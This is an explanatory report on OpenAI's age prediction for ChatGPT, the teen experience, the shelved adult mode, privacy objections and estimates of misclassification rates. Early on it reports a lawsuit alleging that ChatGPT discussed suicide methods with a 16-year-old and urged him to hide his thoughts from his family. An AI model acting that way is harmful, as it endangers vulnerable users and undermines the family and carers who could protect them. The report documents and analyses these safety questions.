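# OpenAI's age prediction system and the under-18 ChatGPT experience

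## Why did OpenAI decide to treat users under 18 differently?

Since January 2026, OpenAI has used age prediction software to estimate whether each ChatGPT account belongs to someone under 18. If the software estimates that it does, the account gets a restricted version of ChatGPT called the under-18 experience. OpenAI expanded this version on 18 August 2026 and renamed it ChatGPT for Teens. The policy dates from 16 September 2025, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company would put teenagers' safety ahead of their privacy and freedom.

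Before then, OpenAI did little to find out how old its users were. It set a minimum age of 13 and asked new users for their birth date but didn't check it.

### Pressure on OpenAI in August and September 2025

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide the following April. On 26 August 2025 his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco. In their complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), they allege that ChatGPT became their son's closest confidant, discussed methods of suicide with him over several months and urged him to hide his thoughts from his family.

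They argue, in part, that a reasonable company would have built in parental controls and age verification, which checks a user's age against evidence the user supplies. They asked the court to require age verification for ChatGPT users and parental consent for every minor. They also wanted OpenAI to alert parents when a minor expressed suicidal thoughts.

In September the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and xAI, to explain how they test and monitor the effects of their chatbots on children and teenagers. The FTC (2025) also asked how the companies enforce their age restrictions and make money from user engagement. It issued the orders under its power to conduct broad studies without a specific law enforcement purpose, so they did not accuse OpenAI of breaking any law.

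Then, on 16 September, a Senate subcommittee held what Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, called the first major hearing by US lawmakers on the safety of AI chatbots. Three parents testified. One of them, Matthew Raine, told the senators that ChatGPT had spent months "coaching" his son towards suicide (*Written Testimony*, 2025). According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the witnesses called for safety testing of chatbots and possibly for age assurance, a general term for methods of establishing a user's age. Altman published his post the same day.

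### Altman's argument

Altman's *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (2025) is short, and he begins it by admitting that some of OpenAI's principles conflict.

Altman first discusses privacy. People tell chatbots increasingly personal things, and he compares these conversations to those between a patient and a doctor or a client and a lawyer. Much of what is said in those conversations is legally privileged, which broadly means that a court cannot force its disclosure. Altman wants the same protection for conversations with AI and says OpenAI is pressing policymakers for it. He allows some exceptions. Automated systems will look for serious misuse, and OpenAI may pass the most serious cases, such as a threat to someone's life, to human reviewers.

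His next principle is freedom. Users should be able to use ChatGPT as they like "within very broad bounds of safety". He writes that OpenAI's internal phrase for this is "Treat our adult users like adults". He gives two examples of how ChatGPT should depart from its defaults when an adult asks. By default it will not flirt much, but an adult who wants flirtatious talk should get it. He calls the second example much more difficult. By default ChatGPT should not give instructions for suicide, but it should help an adult write a story that depicts a suicide.

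The last principle is protecting teenagers. For them, he puts safety ahead of privacy and freedom, because the technology is new and powerful and minors need significant protection. He does not apply this ranking to adults. Under the teenage rules, ChatGPT will not flirt even if the user asks, and it will not discuss suicide or self-harm even in fiction.

Altman wants ChatGPT to help a 35-year-old novelist with a story about a suicide but refuse a 15-year-old pupil, even though their requests can read exactly the same. OpenAI therefore needs some indication of the user's age to decide which rule applies. It could avoid this by applying one set of rules to everyone, but the teenage rules would restrict the freedom Altman promises adults, and the adult rules would remove the protection he promises teenagers.

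The policy also affects adults' privacy, because OpenAI cannot identify minors without examining every user. Altman says OpenAI will estimate age from how people use ChatGPT, and he considers a ChatGPT account among the most sensitive a person will ever have. When in doubt, OpenAI will assume the user is under 18. In some cases or countries it may ask for an ID, which Altman calls "a privacy compromise for adults" but a worthy tradeoff.

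Altman says little about why the tradeoff is worthy. Presumably, an adult who shows an ID gives up some privacy but gets full use of ChatGPT, whereas a teenager who gets the adult rules by mistake could come to serious harm. That reasoning is plausible, but it depends on how many adults have to show an ID and what happens to the documents, and Altman gives no estimate of either.

Altman is fairly open that teenagers give up more than adults do. A 17-year-old who is serious about writing can't get the help with a story about suicide that an 18-year-old can. Teenagers also lose some of the confidentiality he wants for everyone else. If a user under 18 has suicidal thoughts, OpenAI will try to contact the parents, and if it cannot reach them and harm is imminent, it will contact the authorities. *Building towards age prediction* (2025), a companion post OpenAI published the same day, also puts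 teen safety ahead of privacy and freedom.

The argument uses age as a rough proxy for vulnerability, which leaves a gap for adults. An adult in crisis can claim to be writing a novel just as a teenager can, and knowing that the user is over 18 does not help distinguish a novelist from someone in danger. The Raines asked for safeguards for "minors and other vulnerable users", and several of these, such as ending any conversation in which a user raises methods of suicide, would apply at every age. The protections Altman's post describes for adults are a default refusal to give suicide instructions and monitoring for threats to life. Whether these are enough does not depend on how well OpenAI can identify minors.

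### Adult mode

Once OpenAI can sort users by age, it can also loosen the rules for adults. It had already started to do so in February 2025, when it revised the Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave, to permit written erotica and other sensitive material in appropriate contexts. OpenAI described this as a move away from "AI paternalism", according to *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’* (Nolan, 2025).

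On 14 October 2025, four weeks after his post on teenagers, Altman wrote on X that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of caution about mental health, and that this had made it less useful and enjoyable for many people without mental health problems. He said OpenAI would now relax the limits and, in December, allow "erotica for verified adults", as 404 Media's *ChatGPT’s Hail Mary* reported. The planned option became known as adult mode.

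The entrepreneur Mark Cuban was among the first to object. He doubted that OpenAI could keep minors out and expected parents to block ChatGPT rather than trust the company to try. Fortune (2025) reported that he worried mainly about children forming emotional relationships with a chatbot without their parents knowing, and less about adults reading erotica. Altman replied the next day that erotica was "just one example" of more freedom for adults and that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world". He compared the plan to the age limits on R-rated films (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*).

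OpenAI did not launch adult mode in December 2025. On December 11, Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told reporters that she now expected it in the first quarter of 2026. *ChatGPT’s ‘adult mode’ is expected to debut in Q1 2026* (Peters, 2025) reported her saying that OpenAI wanted to get better at age prediction first. So by then the company was presenting age prediction as a precondition for erotica as well as a protection for teenagers.

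OpenAI's own advisers unanimously opposed adult mode when the company briefed them on it in January 2026. OpenAI had introduced the council of eight researchers and experts on the day of Altman's October announcement, to advise the company and help define healthy interactions with AI for all ages, according to its *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025). The members argued that erotica from a chatbot could foster unhealthy emotional dependence and that minors would find ways to reach it. One member warned of a "sexy suicide coach", thinking of users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT.

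The Wall Street Journal broke this story, and The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* summarised it. OpenAI had already told the council that it would go ahead. Its staff also worried about compulsive use and a drift towards more extreme content, among other things. At one point, age prediction was misclassifying about 12% of minors as adults. By this stage, OpenAI planned to allow only text. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* added OpenAI's reply that its age prediction met industry standards and that no such system would ever be foolproof.

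In early March 2026 OpenAI delayed adult mode a second time. It wanted to work on higher priorities such as making ChatGPT more intelligent and more personal, and it still intended to release the feature, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI has some bad news for ChatGPT's horniest users* (2026). Later that month it gave up the plan with no new date. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), drawing on the Financial Times, lists several causes:

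- OpenAI had trained its models to avoid sexual content, and engineers found it hard to reverse this safely. When they trained on sexual material, the models also produced illegal scenarios that proved difficult to filter out.
- Some employees could not square the work with OpenAI's stated mission of building AI that benefits humanity.
- Some investors asked why the company would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside".
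- Age prediction still made too many mistakes for a product that had to keep minors out.

OpenAI said it would do long-term research on the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding anything. On 6 September 2026, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that adult mode still had no launch date and that the restrictions on erotic content remained. OpenAI appears not to have revived adult mode since then.

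### The dispute over OpenAI's motives

Critics have offered two less flattering explanations for the age policy than Altman's. One is that OpenAI adopted it so it could launch a profitable adult product.

There is decent evidence that money played a part. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Nolan that OpenAI had seen "a strong demand signal from users" for emotional and erotic conversation. She thought the company might be trying to keep its market share and draw users from specialised companion services such as Replika. An expert on dating chatbots said erotica would bring OpenAI "quick money" because subscriptions were not earning much (O'Brien, 2025, *Dating chatbot expert*). Altman suggested that erotic content would increase growth and revenue, according to The Decoder's summary of the Journal's reporting.

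In August 2025, Altman had told the video journalist Cleo Abram that he was proud of how little OpenAI let itself be distracted by things that would "juice growth or revenue" at the expense of its long-term goals. As an example, he said it had not put a "sex bot avatar" in ChatGPT. The October plan sits awkwardly with that statement but does not flatly contradict it, because text that an adult asks for is not the same as an avatar built to hold people's attention.

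But preparation for erotica does not explain the whole policy very well. If that had been the only purpose of age prediction, OpenAI would have had little reason to keep investing in it after March 2026. OpenAI kept the system, and five months later it expanded the under-18 experience into ChatGPT for Teens.

The other explanation is that OpenAI wanted legal cover, which fits those later events better. The case for it is largely circumstantial. Altman announced age prediction three weeks after the Raines sued and on the day that Matthew Raine testified. Much of what he announced resembles what the Raines had asked the court to impose, including parental controls and contacting parents about suicidal thoughts. *Teen Safety is the Price of Admission for OpenAI and Its Peers* (J, 2025), by a consultant on youth safety, counted three OpenAI posts on the subject in two weeks. The legal pressure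 also grew. The Next Web reported that by March 2026 OpenAI faced at least eight lawsuits over users' deaths and had told investors that the lawsuits were among the top risks to its business.

Either a wish to protect teenagers or a wish to limit liability would have led OpenAI to build something like the under-18 experience, and to hurry after August 2025, so none of this shows that its concern for teenagers was insincere. OpenAI's one notable departure from the Raines' demands was to estimate everyone's age but verify it only sometimes. Altman's privacy principle would explain that choice, as would a reluctance to lose customers by asking for ID.

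OpenAI says it is treating adults as adults, and the timing partly supports this explanation. It revised the Model Spec in February, before Adam Raine's death, and Altman used the flirtation example a month before he mentioned erotica. OpenAI was already committed to looser rules for adults before the lawsuit, so it did not invent the principle in October to justify adult mode. It may still have held the principle partly because looser rules help sell its product.

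In *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, the technology journalist Mike Elgan (2026) accepts that the teenage version is safer and asks why only teenagers get it. He argues that by launching ChatGPT for Teens, OpenAI admitted that it knows how to make its chatbot less harmful but chooses not to do so for adults because the harms are profitable. Altman's freedom principle is one answer to Elgan's question, since it lets adults take risks that OpenAI will not let teenagers take. Some adults want to take those risks, as shown by the almost six thousand people who signed a petition to keep GPT-4o, an older model that some users regarded as a friend or a romantic partner.

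The answer is convincing for violent fiction and probably for erotica itself. It is much less convincing for emotional dependence, where the user's wish to continue may be part of the problem. The council's warning about dependence was not limited to minors. When OpenAI said in March that it would study emotional attachment before deciding on adult mode, it accepted that being over 18 is not enough to resolve the concern.

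## How does ChatGPT decide who is under 18, and how can an adult correct it?

ChatGPT asks new users for a birth date, and OpenAI then uses software to estimate from their activity whether they are adults. An adult whom the system mistakes for a teenager can usually correct this by sending a selfie or a photo of an ID to Persona, an outside company that verifies ages for OpenAI.

### Ways to establish age

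Age assurance covers several quite different methods. OpenAI staff described some of them to European online safety organisations in April 2026, according to Better Internet for Kids' *Meeting with OpenAI* (2026).

- **Age declaration:** users state their own age, usually by giving a date of birth. This reveals little about them, but anyone can lie.
- **Age prediction:** a platform infers age from behaviour, such as what people ask for and when they are active.
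- **Facial age estimation:** software judges from an image how old someone looks.
- **Document check:** a company reads the date of birth on an ID and may compare the ID photo with the user's face.

OpenAI uses the term "age verification" for both a selfie and a document check. But under the definitions in *Allegato A delibera 96/25/CONS* (2025), from Italy's communications regulator AGCOM, facial recognition and AI-based methods count as estimation. Verification means a system that relies on physical identifiers or verified sources of identification and gives a high degree of certainty. By that standard, a selfie on its own gives only another estimate. For a 19-year-old who looks 16, a selfie might repeat the original mistake, while a passport would prove their age.

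The term "age prediction" is not standard. Biometric Update's *For ChatGPT, OpenAI rolls out age inference system similar to YouTube's* describes it as the latest case of a company renaming a method while an international standard, ISO/IEC 27566-1, is meant to make the vocabulary consistent.

### What the prediction uses

OpenAI began rolling out age prediction on ChatGPT's consumer plans on 20 January 2026. Its announcement, *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), lists four signals: how long the account has existed, the times of day when the user is typically active, patterns of use over time, and the user's stated age. OpenAI's current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, also lists the general topics a user talks about. *OpenAI will estimate ChatGPT users’ ages from their activity* (Kicevski, 2026) reported topics as a signal as early as 12 February, about three weeks after the rollout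 began.

OpenAI has not explained what it learns from each signal, but some of it is easy to guess. For example, a pupil may ask about algebra homework in the late afternoon and rarely use ChatGPT during lessons, though parents and teachers ask about algebra homework too. Account age is weak evidence for now because ChatGPT only launched in November 2022, so even one of the oldest accounts could belong to someone who joined at 13 and is now 17.

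In describing age prediction at the April meeting, OpenAI staff also mentioned language, the content a user requests and device settings. They seem to have been defining age prediction in general, so it is unclear whether ChatGPT uses all of these signals.

OpenAI has not published what kind of model makes the prediction, how much weight each signal carries, or the threshold at which an account counts as under 18. It may have a good reason, since IT Brief UK reported concerns that sophisticated users could mask the behaviour typical of their age, and a list of weights would help them. But without these details, an adult wrongly classified as under 18 can't find out which habits caused the mistake, and outside researchers can't easily check whether the system misclassifies some groups more often, such as adults who have gone back to school.

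### The rule for uncertain cases

In September 2025 OpenAI promised to default to the under-18 experience if it was not confident about someone's age or had incomplete information. In January 2026 it promised "a safer experience" in the same circumstances. People who use ChatGPT without logging in also get a more protective version, according to OpenAI's *A European youth safety blueprint for AI chatbots* (2026), a set of policy proposals from May.

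How cautious this rule is depends on the threshold, the estimated probability of being a minor at which OpenAI restricts an account. A user with a 30% probability would get the teenage version if the threshold were 20%, but would keep the adult version if it were 50%. A lower threshold catches more minors but also puts more adults in the teenage version. OpenAI's promise seems to require a threshold well below 50%, because a 30% chance of being wrong is too high to count as confidence, but OpenAI has not given a figure.

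New accounts are harder because OpenAI knows almost nothing about how their users behave. Taken literally, the promise would put every new adult in the under-18 experience until enough evidence built up. OpenAI doesn't describe this on its help page. It says only that eligible accounts get the teenage version if the system judges that the user could be a minor, and it doesn't define eligibility. A stated adult birth date may be enough at first, but OpenAI hasn't said so.

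### What happens to an account

OpenAI automatically places users who enter an age between 13 and 17 in the teenage version of ChatGPT, according to its *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). A 30-year-old who gives his real birth date could still be placed there, because OpenAI also uses age prediction as an extra safety check and says it can override the date a user gave at sign-up.

An adult may use the adult version of ChatGPT for months and then lose it, because predictions can change over time. OpenAI does not say how often it updates them. If a new prediction suggests that the user may be under 18, OpenAI moves their account to ChatGPT for Teens, emails them and prompts them in ChatGPT to verify their age. Their account stays active throughout. They can ignore the prompt and stay under the teenage restrictions indefinitely, unless they live somewhere that requires verification.

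An adult can see how OpenAI has classified them under Settings > Account > Age. The page shows only whether ChatGPT treats them as under 18 or as an adult, and they can't edit their birth date there. To get the adult version back, they can select "Verify age" and follow Persona's instructions. If Persona confirms that they are 18 or older, OpenAI removes the restrictions, though this may take a short time.

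An adult who fails the age check may remain under the restrictions. According to OpenAI's help page *Why am I being asked to verify my age?*, Persona limits the number of failed attempts, and an adult who reaches the limit has to contact OpenAI support.

In January OpenAI said that adults wrongly placed in the teenage version of ChatGPT would "always have a fast, simple way to confirm their age". It now guarantees verification at any time only to adults whom an updated prediction has moved out of the adult version. It tells everyone else to check whether the option is available, because it varies by account. So an adult who has been in the teenage version from the start, perhaps after mistyping a birth year, may not have the option. In November OpenAI also acknowledged a fault in its mobile apps that showed the verification button to people who could not use it.

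An adult may be able to leave ChatGPT for Teens without using Persona. OpenAI says an account leaves ChatGPT for Teens if ChatGPT "determines" that the user is 18 or older. A later prediction may be able to reverse an earlier one, but OpenAI doesn't explain what such a determination involves.

### What Persona collects

In January, OpenAI described age verification as taking a selfie. It now says that Persona may ask for a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. In Italy, Persona may ask for both.

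A live selfie is a photo taken in real time with a phone or webcam. For a document check, the user uploads a photo of a valid passport, driving licence or other government ID that shows a full name, a date of birth and a face. Persona reads the date of birth and checks that the selfie matches the photo on the ID. Users may cover ID numbers, such as a Social Security number, before uploading the photo. Those who cannot take a selfie can use an ID instead.

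OpenAI says that Persona deletes the selfie and ID within seven days after verification and that OpenAI never receives either. OpenAI gets only a date of birth or an age prediction. Presumably the date comes from an ID and the prediction from a selfie.

Age verification restores access for an adult wrongly placed in the under-18 experience. OpenAI also stops running age prediction on an account after its user verifies, so no later prediction can move the adult back.

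### Arrival in the EU

OpenAI said in January 2026 that age prediction would reach the EU "in the coming weeks", after it had accounted for regional requirements, but the rollout took much longer. At the April meeting, OpenAI staff said the system was not yet available in the EU but would be soon, and the company again said "soon" in its May blueprint.

OpenAI does not appear to have announced a launch date for age prediction in the EU. Its *ChatGPT release notes* record the January rollout but contain no entry for the EU up to 30 October. The missing entry is only weak evidence that the system had not launched there, because the notes also omit ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI certainly launched. The best evidence is in the November version of the help page, where OpenAI tells users in Italy that they too are exempt from age prediction after a Persona check. The exemption would be pointless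 if OpenAI did not run age prediction in Italy, so the system probably reached at least part of the EU between May and November 2026.

On 31 August, ChatGPT became the first AI chatbot on the EU's list of digital services that face tougher safety rules, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (2026).

### Compulsory verification in Italy

In most places, an adult can decline to verify their age and keep using the under-18 version. But OpenAI says the law in "some locations" requires users to verify their age before they continue using ChatGPT. Italy is the only one it names. In February, Kicevski reported that Italian users had 60 days to complete the check.

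OpenAI deactivates Italian accounts whose owners miss the deadline. The owners can then verify their age from the deactivation screen or restart the process through Stripe, a payments company that also checks identities. The Stripe check restores access but does not change whether OpenAI treats the user as a teenager. An Italian adult who missed the deadline and was also wrongly classified as a teenager may therefore have to prove their age twice, first to Stripe and then to Persona.

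Italy's current age check seems to serve a different purpose from age prediction. It likely originates in an April 2023 order from Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, although OpenAI attributes it only to "legal requirements". The order required OpenAI to plan an age verification system and introduce it by 30 September that year. The system had to exclude from ChatGPT children under 13 and any minors who lacked their parents' consent, whereas age prediction determines which version of ChatGPT a user gets.

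The Garante later fined OpenAI €15 million. Among other failings, it found that the company had no adequate age verification system to protect children under 13, SecurityWeek reported. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate, saying it was nearly 20 times its Italian revenue in the relevant period. The Court of Rome has since set the fine aside, according to *Recent trends on age verification in Europe*, an April 2026 briefing by the law firm Legance. OpenAI's help page on compulsory checks still refers to a deadline for users in Italy.

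### Privacy objections

Altman accepted some loss of adult privacy when he announced the policy, but he gave little detail about what profiling every user would involve.

In its May blueprint, OpenAI argues that AI companies should use age prediction tools that collect as little sensitive personal data as possible, and that users should be able to appeal. This is a good argument against asking everyone for ID. Most of the signals come from ordinary account use, and an adult the system classifies correctly may never have to show ID.

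That OpenAI may collect little extra data is a weaker defence of the profiling itself, because OpenAI still puts the existing data to a new use. Someone who asks ChatGPT about a debt or a divorce wants advice, and probably doesn't expect the question to help determine their age. OpenAI says it considers "general topics", which suggests broad categories rather than a close reading of each conversation, but it does not explain on its help page how it extracts those topics. Altman compared these conversations to those with a doctor, so users have some reason to want a more precise answer.

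OpenAI provides an email address for people who object to age prediction. It also suggests that they verify their age with Persona, since verification ends prediction. But the settings do not show the "Verify age" option for accounts that OpenAI has already identified as belonging to adults, so an adult whom the system has classified correctly may be unable to opt out this way. Those who can must accept another intrusion by providing a face scan or an ID.

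Adults wrongly placed in the under-18 experience face the same privacy risk, even though the error was OpenAI's. OpenAI replies that verification is optional outside the places that require it, that it never sees the documents, and that Persona soon deletes them. Quick deletion reduces the damage a breach could do, but Persona still holds the files for up to a week, and users have to trust that it deletes them. IT Brief UK described the storage of IDs by outside vendors as a continuing security risk and pointed to earlier breaches at other technology firms. Verification is also harder to decline for a novelist who needs the adult version for work than for someone who uses ChatGPT for recipes.

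The Austrian Academy of Sciences' technology assessment institute (ITA, 2025) called online age checks ineffective, excessive and risky, and found high risks to data protection. It preferred giving platforms more responsibility and teaching users to look after themselves online. Its study covered age checks in general, not OpenAI's system, but its criticism that they are excessive applies fairly directly to a system that profiles all its users.

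Data protection authorities, however, have also objected to weak age checks. The Garante demanded stronger checks from OpenAI, and Britain's Information Commissioner's Office raised a similar concern with Reddit, which had relied on users to declare their own ages. Legance reports that the British regulator considered that Reddit had no valid legal basis for processing the data of children under 13 without an effective age check. A company can therefore break privacy law by checking too little as well as by collecting too much. If OpenAI went back to trusting the birth dates users give, it would spare adults the profiling but risk the same complaint.

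Less intrusive methods may eventually help. ITA found that the EU's own age verification tools use little data but suit only a limited range of situations. OpenAI suggests in its blueprint that operating systems and app stores could supply a user's age where possible. That might reduce the need to infer age from conversations, although Apple and Google would have to establish the age of everyone who owns a phone.

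## How often is age prediction wrong?

OpenAI has not published an error rate for age prediction. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that the system had at times classed about 12% of minors as adults. A test published in October 2026 used a handful of accounts, and the system did not restrict any of them, even after the testers said they were 13.

### Missed minors and misplaced adults

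Age prediction can fail in two ways. It can treat a 15-year-old as an adult, so the teenager uses ChatGPT without the extra protections (a missed minor). It can also put a 40-year-old in the under-18 experience (a misplaced adult).

Lowering the threshold for restricting an account catches more minors but also restricts more adults. Suppose the system gives each of 1,000 accounts a 30% probability of belonging to a minor, and its estimates are right on average. Then 300 of these accounts belong to minors and 700 to adults. With a threshold of 50%, OpenAI would restrict none of them and miss the 300 minors. At 20%, it would restrict them all, protecting the 300 minors but wrongly restricting the 700 adults.

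The threshold therefore implies a judgement about how much worse one error is than the other. At a threshold of 50%, OpenAI would accept at most one misclassified adult for each extra minor it caught, compared with up to four at 20%.

OpenAI can reduce both errors at once only by making its predictions more accurate, for example with better signals.

### The 12% figure

According to The Decoder, the Journal reported that the system "at times" misclassified minors as adults in roughly 12% of cases, and that ChatGPT had about 100 million weekly users under 18. Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI* gives the same error rate, but Keegan also took it from the Journal, so it is not independent confirmation.

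OpenAI defended the system but gave no other error rate. On adult mode, it told the Journal that "getting the experience right will take more time", Futurism reported.

The 12% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many adults the system misclassified as minors at the same threshold, because a system that restricted everybody would miss no minors. The figure is also less worrying if most of the missed minors were 17. A 17-year-old a month from turning 18 is much harder to tell from an adult than a 13-year-old is, and probably needs the protections less.

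In January OpenAI said it would keep improving the system's accuracy, so the rate may well have fallen since the Journal's report. But in August Robbie Torney, who leads AI assessments at the family technology nonprofit Common Sense Media, pointed out that OpenAI had published neither false-positive nor false-negative rates, according to Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*. Torney and Radesky also asked, in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, how well OpenAI detects teenagers who give a false age. On its autumn help page, OpenAI says only that "Age prediction is not perfect."

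### How many people the errors could affect

Suppose 700 million adults and 100 million minors use ChatGPT each week. If the system misses 12% of the minors, it treats 12 million of them as adults and restricts the other 88 million.

There is no public figure for the share of adults it misplaces, so the rates in this table are assumptions.

| Share of adults misplaced | Adults restricted | Minors restricted | Adults as a share of everyone restricted |
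|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7 million | 88 million | 7% |
| 5% | 35 million | 88 million | 28% |
| 10% | 70 million | 88 million | 44% |

Adults outnumber minors seven to one in this example, so even a low error rate among adults affects many people. If the system mistook 5% of adults for minors, more than a quarter of the people in the under-18 experience would be adults. The real number of adults may be higher, since OpenAI staff estimated that ChatGPT had around 900 million weekly users in April, according to Better Internet for Kids.

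The estimate of 12 million missed minors may be too high. Teenagers who give their true age go straight into the under-18 experience, so OpenAI doesn't need to predict their age. If 60 million of the 100 million minors did this, the system would have to find only the other 40 million. Missing 12% of those would leave 4.8 million minors with the adult version.

That assumes the 12% describes only minors whose age OpenAI has to predict. If it describes all minors, including those who gave their real age, then 12 million is correct, but the system would be missing 30% of the 40 million who gave a false age, rather than 12%.

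### Adults in the teenage version

Adults began complaining soon after the rollout in January 2026. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* described the system as a little overzealous and reported that it had placed some adults under the teenage restrictions. Some were also uneasy about giving up privacy to correct the mistake.

These complaints show that the error happens but give little evidence of how often. If the system misplaced one adult in a thousand, that would still be 700,000 people in the example above, enough to produce a lot of angry posts. Complaints are also lopsided evidence, because misplaced adults have a reason to object, while teenagers who lied about their age and got the adult version have good reason to keep quiet.

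A selfie may not correct a wrong age prediction. Rescorla, Arnao and Cooper (2026), in *Age Assurance Online*, explain that facial age estimation cannot reliably tell whether someone is just above or just below an age limit. A careful system therefore has to reject anyone who doesn't look clearly older than the limit. This particularly affects 18- and 19-year-olds, who are probably also among the adults whose behaviour most resembles that of under-18s.

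### Research on inferring age

In *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies*, Lueks, Dreyer and colleagues (2026) found no clear data on the effectiveness of age inference, their term for age prediction. They rate the level of assurance it provides as low. They also note that it is often hard to tell a 15-year-old from a 16-year-old by their behaviour. Telling a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old is presumably hard for the same reason.

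They do see some advantages in age inference. A teenager can borrow a parent's ID for a one-off check, but can't easily change an account's whole history. Age inference can also keep running, so it may detect when a child starts using an account that an adult created.

*Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports error rates from a test of whether a language model could identify minors from a conversation alone. The researchers used synthetic Chinese conversations, about half with minors and half with adults. In the final test, the speakers never directly stated their age or stage of life. The researchers also made the adults hard to classify, for instance by including university students and people preparing for professional exams.

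Their best system identified 90% of the minors, and 94% of the speakers it classed as minors were minors. Those results imply that it classed about 6% of the adults as minors.

Precision would be lower on ChatGPT than the study's 94%, because only one user in eight is a minor in the worked example, compared with half the speakers in the test. With the same error rates, the system would restrict about 90 million minors and 43 million adults, so nearly a third of the people restricted would be adults.

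This makes a 5% error rate among adults seem possible for ChatGPT, but it is only a rough guide. OpenAI can use weeks or months of activity as well as account data, which should make its task easier, but real conversations are messier than synthetic ones.

Zhang and colleagues also show the tradeoff between missing minors and misclassifying adults. When they removed supporting context, such as similar example cases and information about timing, the system identified slightly more of the minors (92%). But it also classified more adults as minors, so the share of its minor classifications that were correct fell from 94% to 87%. Revising the system's instructions in response to its mistakes improved both measures over the initial version.

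Their system treated a speaker as an adult when the evidence was insufficient. OpenAI promises to treat the user as a minor in that case, which should catch more minors but also put more adults in the under-18 experience.

People find the task hard too. Fifty untrained adults read 40 of the dialogues, a selection weighted towards difficult cases, and classified 73% correctly on average. They classified 55% of the borderline cases correctly, barely better than guessing. Some conversations may not contain enough information to show whether the speaker is 17 or 19, and a better model would not help much with those.

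### The test with age-19 accounts

The most direct outside evidence on ChatGPT comes from the Youth AI Safety Institute, which tests AI products for risks to children. Common Sense Media launched the institute in 2026 with an annual budget of $20 million, according to a CNN story carried by KRDO. The institute lists Anthropic, Pinterest and the OpenAI Foundation among its funders, along with several philanthropists and family foundations. Common Sense Media says the institute is solely responsible for its research and evaluations.

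The Institute takes money from both OpenAI's nonprofit foundation and one of OpenAI's main competitors. Its parent organisation has also worked with OpenAI on policy, and in January 2026 the two backed a California ballot measure that would require AI companies to use age assurance (Common Sense Media, 2026). These ties could bias the Institute for or against OpenAI, but its age test is simple enough for others to repeat.

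In a test reported in the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), testers posed as young adolescents on several accounts registered to 19-year-olds. Over seven days, they sent about 1,000 different prompts in more than 160 new chats, during and after school hours. They wrote about starting puberty, locker combinations, summer camps, middle-school homework and needing their parents' permission, and eventually told ChatGPT they were 13.

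ChatGPT never switched any of the accounts to the teenage version or asked for age verification, though its replies reflected what the testers had said. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) quotes the line "At 13, people can also be at wildly different stages of growing" from one reply. Fowler works with the Institute, so his article is a second account of the same test.

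The model that writes ChatGPT's replies and the system that classifies the account do different jobs, and what one detects may not affect the other. This may explain how ChatGPT could discuss being 13 with a user it continued to treat as an adult. Stewart, Kraus and colleagues (2026) reached a related conclusion in *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety*, after testing AI models on recordings of children under 13. The models placed the children above 13 in 2.5% to 42.5% of responses, and one model's answers about age limits contradicted its own numerical estimates. The researchers argue that evaluators should test the whole process that leads to a protection, because a model's performance alone doesn't show whether the protection works.

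The Institute did test the whole chain, but with only several accounts, which is too few to estimate an error rate. It does not give the exact number. All the accounts were based in the San Francisco Bay Area, and the testers were posing as minors. A real 13-year-old might reveal less about her age in a week but leave a more natural pattern of use, which OpenAI says it considers. At least one account was on a paid plan, which might make its owner look older, although OpenAI does not list payment as a signal.

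Seven days may also be too short for the test, since OpenAI might have restricted the testers' accounts after a month. Rescorla and colleagues consider behavioural signals more suitable as a backup than as the main age check, because the signals cannot establish a user's age on first contact. Lueks and colleagues make the same point and warn that users could avoid detection by opening a series of short-lived accounts.

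Even so, the result is hard to explain as bad luck. If the system missed 12% of such accounts independently, the chance of missing all three would be less than 1 in 500. This calculation is rough, because the same organisation ran the accounts in similar ways, so they were not really independent. But the system almost certainly misses more than 12% of 13-year-olds in their first week with an adult birth date. They should be among the easiest minors to recognise, particularly once they have stated their age.

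### The promise to restrict uncertain users

According to Better Internet for Kids, OpenAI staff told European safety organisations in April that accounts would default to a safer experience if there was "any uncertainty", a stronger version of the company's promise about uncertain cases. An account with an adult birth date whose owner repeatedly says she is 13 should count as uncertain. The test suggests that OpenAI either gives the birth date enough weight to settle the question of age, at least for the first week, or does not apply the promise to every account.

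One sentence may not justify restricting an account, because an adult might be writing dialogue for a novel or quoting a child. But the testers gave many consistent signs of being under 18 over a week, and if they had really been 19, they could have verified their age to get the adult version back. A policy that puts teenagers' safety first should accept the risk of mistakenly restricting an adult.

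The Youth AI Safety Institute wants OpenAI to treat all users as under 18 unless they have verified their age. This would catch far more minors, but in the worked example it would also restrict almost all of the 700 million adults until they supplied a selfie or an ID. Rescorla and colleagues conclude that no technically feasible system could keep out every minor without blocking large numbers of adults.

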